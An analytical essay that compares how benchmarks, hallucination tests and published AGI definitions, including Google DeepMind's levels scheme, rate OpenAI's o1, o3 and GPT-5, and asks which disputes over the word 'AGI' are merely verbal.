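Tools can also change a result without any change to the model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies seldom disclose how the parts fit together and customers use them together anyway. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. For example, a system that can search the web can do well on a history quiz without remembering any history. Their solution is to allow or forbid tools for each test and to give the human participants the same tools.

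Hendrycks and colleagues forbid most help from tools such as web search, whereas Cowen and Mollick judged o3 with that help. This is a good reason to expect a lower rating from the AGI Score, even apart from its broader range of tasks. Web search would probably let o3 recover some of the four hallucination points, but the AGI Score's rules would not count them.

### Whether the measures agree on the order

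Most measures that cover all three models rank them in the order of release.

| Measure | o1 | Released o3 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's 50% time horizon, original tasks | About 40 minutes | 94 minutes | 137 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 35% (high effort) | 53% (medium effort) | 65.7% (high effort) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.9% (o1-pro, low effort) | 3.0% (medium effort) | 9.9% (high effort) |

The agreement carries some weight because software tasks and coloured grids have little in common. The Decoder reported that released o3 surpassed o1 on ARC-AGI-1 by "about 20 percent". That figure fits a gap in percentage points, since in relative terms o3's 53% is about 50% higher than o1's best score. The ARC-AGI-2 row is weaker evidence than it looks because only GPT-5's score is clearly above the noise.

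o3-preview, the December 2024 model, outscored GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-1, but at a far higher cost per puzzle. Ranking by score alone therefore puts o3-preview first.

Hallucination is the other exception, and the ranking depends on how correct and false answers are combined into one score. On PersonQA, released o3 gave more correct answers than o1 (59% against 47%) but also more false ones (33% against 16%). If only correct answers count, o3 ranks higher. If each false answer subtracts a point, o1 ranks higher, by 31 to 26. The ranking also reverses on SimpleQA, where o3 leads by two points on correct answers but trails by five once false ones are subtracted. Which rule is right depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. A doctor checking a drug dose should prefer the penalty, but someone collecting ideas for a novel might not.

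Kazemi called o1 AGI and Cowen called o3 AGI. These yes-or-no verdicts can't be used to rank the two models because both received the same one.

### Disputes that survive without the word "AGI"

Some of these disputes may be only about words. One test is to have each side restate its claim without the disputed word. If neither side then asserts anything about the world that the other denies, the dispute was merely verbal.

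In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum prompted by Cowen's verdict, Milan doubts that "AGI" is defined well enough to be useful. Milan's correspondent Andrew Conner compared asking when AGI arrived to asking when machines outperformed humans at mechanical tasks. Machines dig far better than people, save some time on the dishes, and still struggle to sew clothes. Each of those facts is clear, but no single date answers the question.

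The "Reasoner" label for o1 and o3's 3% score on ARC-AGI-2 make a good first test, although the dispute is over the terms "Reasoner" and "human-level" and neither verdict uses the word "AGI". The verdicts concern different models, but that doesn't explain the conflict, because o1-pro scored only 0.9% on the same puzzles.

Altman's case is that o1 answers hard science questions more accurately than the PhDs OpenAI recruited, and writes impressive Python. ARC Prize's case is that such models solve almost none of a set of puzzles on which the average volunteer scores 60%. Both can be true, but the published definition of level 2 requires AI to do "basic problem-solving tasks" as well as someone with a doctorate. ARC Prize found no clear link between its volunteers' occupations and their scores, so a group of people with doctorates should score something like 60% on the puzzles, against about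 1% for o1-pro. Anyone who counts the puzzles as basic problem-solving has to reject that prediction or give up the claim that o1 was at level 2.

That is a real contradiction, and the evidence is against Altman. His claim could be defended by limiting "basic problem-solving" to exam-style questions, but that would make the phrase "human-level problem solving" misleading. ARC-AGI-2 did not exist when Altman spoke, but o1-preview's poor results on ARC-AGI-1 were already public.

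Cowen's verdict and the 57% look much more opposed. He said that o3 was AGI, and Hendrycks's group said that GPT-5, a later and mostly stronger model, was a little over halfway there. Yet without the word they agree on a good deal:

- Hendrycks and colleagues write that current AI systems are "far smarter on some specific tasks" than well-educated people. Cowen would be happy with that.
- Cowen concedes that simple questions can trick o3, and nowhere claims that it remembers last week's conversation or can keep a beat.
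- Cowen expected no significant move in securities prices. Hendrycks's group states that its score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

The remaining conflict is between Cowen's claim, in the passage that New Savanna quotes, that o3 beats humans "pretty much across the board" and the view of Hendrycks's group that current AI systems are narrower overall than well-educated people. If Cowen's claim covers memory, vision and hearing, it is wrong, and GPT-5's sub-scores show by how much. His weaker claim about a vast array of topics is consistent with the AGI Score. So is his claim that experts would do worse on his three questions, which no item in the score tests.

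The two verdicts that use the same word in opposite ways therefore disagree about less than the two that never mention it.

A dispute over a word can have practical consequences if the word appears in a contract. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares AGI, and a panel of independent experts must now verify any such declaration. This limits OpenAI's power to declare AGI when it suits the company, but even with every score in the tables above, the panel would have to choose a criterion before it could decide.

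In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd prefers to drop the term "AGI" where possible and ask narrower questions, such as whether AI can automate coding or do most remote work as cheaply as a skilled person. These questions are easier to answer with evidence, but people probably keep using "AGI" because a single word is convenient.

### Google DeepMind's levels

An independent scheme might be able to settle the rating. The best-known candidate, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), predates all three models. It rates a system's performance on a scale and, separately, how general the system is.

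| Level | Name | Performance required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The fifth version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* renames level 4 "Exceptional". "Skilled" adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing counts only adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking and learning. It may perform above that level on some tasks without moving up.

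Several definitions of AGI correspond to different levels on this scale. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier definitions, and place the OpenAI charter's definition nearer "Virtuoso". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time were already AGI, and their definition belongs at "Emerging". People who agree on a system's level can therefore disagree about whether it is AGI.

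Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 "Emerging" in September 2023, a year before o1. METR, in an overview of AI risk, repeats that rating for "systems like ChatGPT and Gemini" without naming versions. Todd reports that the scheme's 2025 update still rates AI "Emerging" and not yet "Competent". He agrees with that rating, in a reply to people who thought that GPT-5.3, a successor to GPT-5, was AGI. By that reasoning, o1, o3 and GPT-5 are no higher than "Emerging" either. But none of these ratings comes from testing the three models against the scheme's own criteria, and the available evidence points to several levels at once.

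| Evidence | Nearest level on that task |
| --- | --- |
| o1 at the 89th percentile on Codeforces | Competent, one point short of Expert |
| o3 about level with METR's contractors on software tasks | Competent |
| GPT-5 as good as or better than experts in about half of OpenAI's knowledge-work cases | About Competent |
| Released o3 at 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where volunteers average 60% | Below Emerging |
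| GPT-5 at zero for long-term memory storage | Below Emerging, most likely |

Turning this into one level requires knowing how many other tasks fall on each side. Morris and colleagues propose no list of tasks and do not fix the share that a system must pass, although they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. GPT-5 might well be "Competent" on a list made up mostly of software and exam questions, but it would stay at "Emerging" on one with many tasks that depend on sight, hearing and memory.

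Morris and colleagues also say critics can show that a system is not AGI at a given level simply by finding tasks that people typically can do and the system cannot. This rule judges a system by its worst results, which is hard to reconcile with the "most tasks" condition. Applied strictly, it would put o3 below "Emerging", since unskilled volunteers easily beat it on ARC-AGI-2. It would do the same to the ChatGPT of 2023, whose underlying models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-1, yet Morris and colleagues rated it "Emerging". They cannot have meant the rule strictly. A looser version would have to specify how many failed tasks are enough, and they don't.

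Metacognition is another gap. Morris and colleagues want a test of AGI to include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, which requires a sense of one's own limits. o3's PersonQA results are relevant because it rarely declined to answer, but nobody can turn them into a percentile without a human score.

The scheme also leaves unclear which version of a model to rate. Morris and colleagues hold that a system's potential matters, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so o3-preview counts although no customer could use it. But they also want tests to reflect performance in real use. They estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, was at "Expert" level in theory but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write good enough instructions for it. The two versions of o3, which scored 87.5% and 53%, raise the same problem, except that the limit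 in practice is cost rather than users' skill.

Google DeepMind's researchers have since changed both the human reference group and the rule for combining results. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Shane Legg, compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For specialist work, this is a lower standard than skilled adults. They place the system at a percentile on each of ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, and publish the profile without a total. Response speed is not among the ten, so GPT-5's poor result for speed in the AGI Score would count separately. The breadth requirement is stricter, however, because a system that lags behind people in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". GPT-5 would probably fail this requirement because it cannot store memories.

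Burnell and colleagues drew profiles only for three hypothetical systems. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient to place a real one, because the benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on them.
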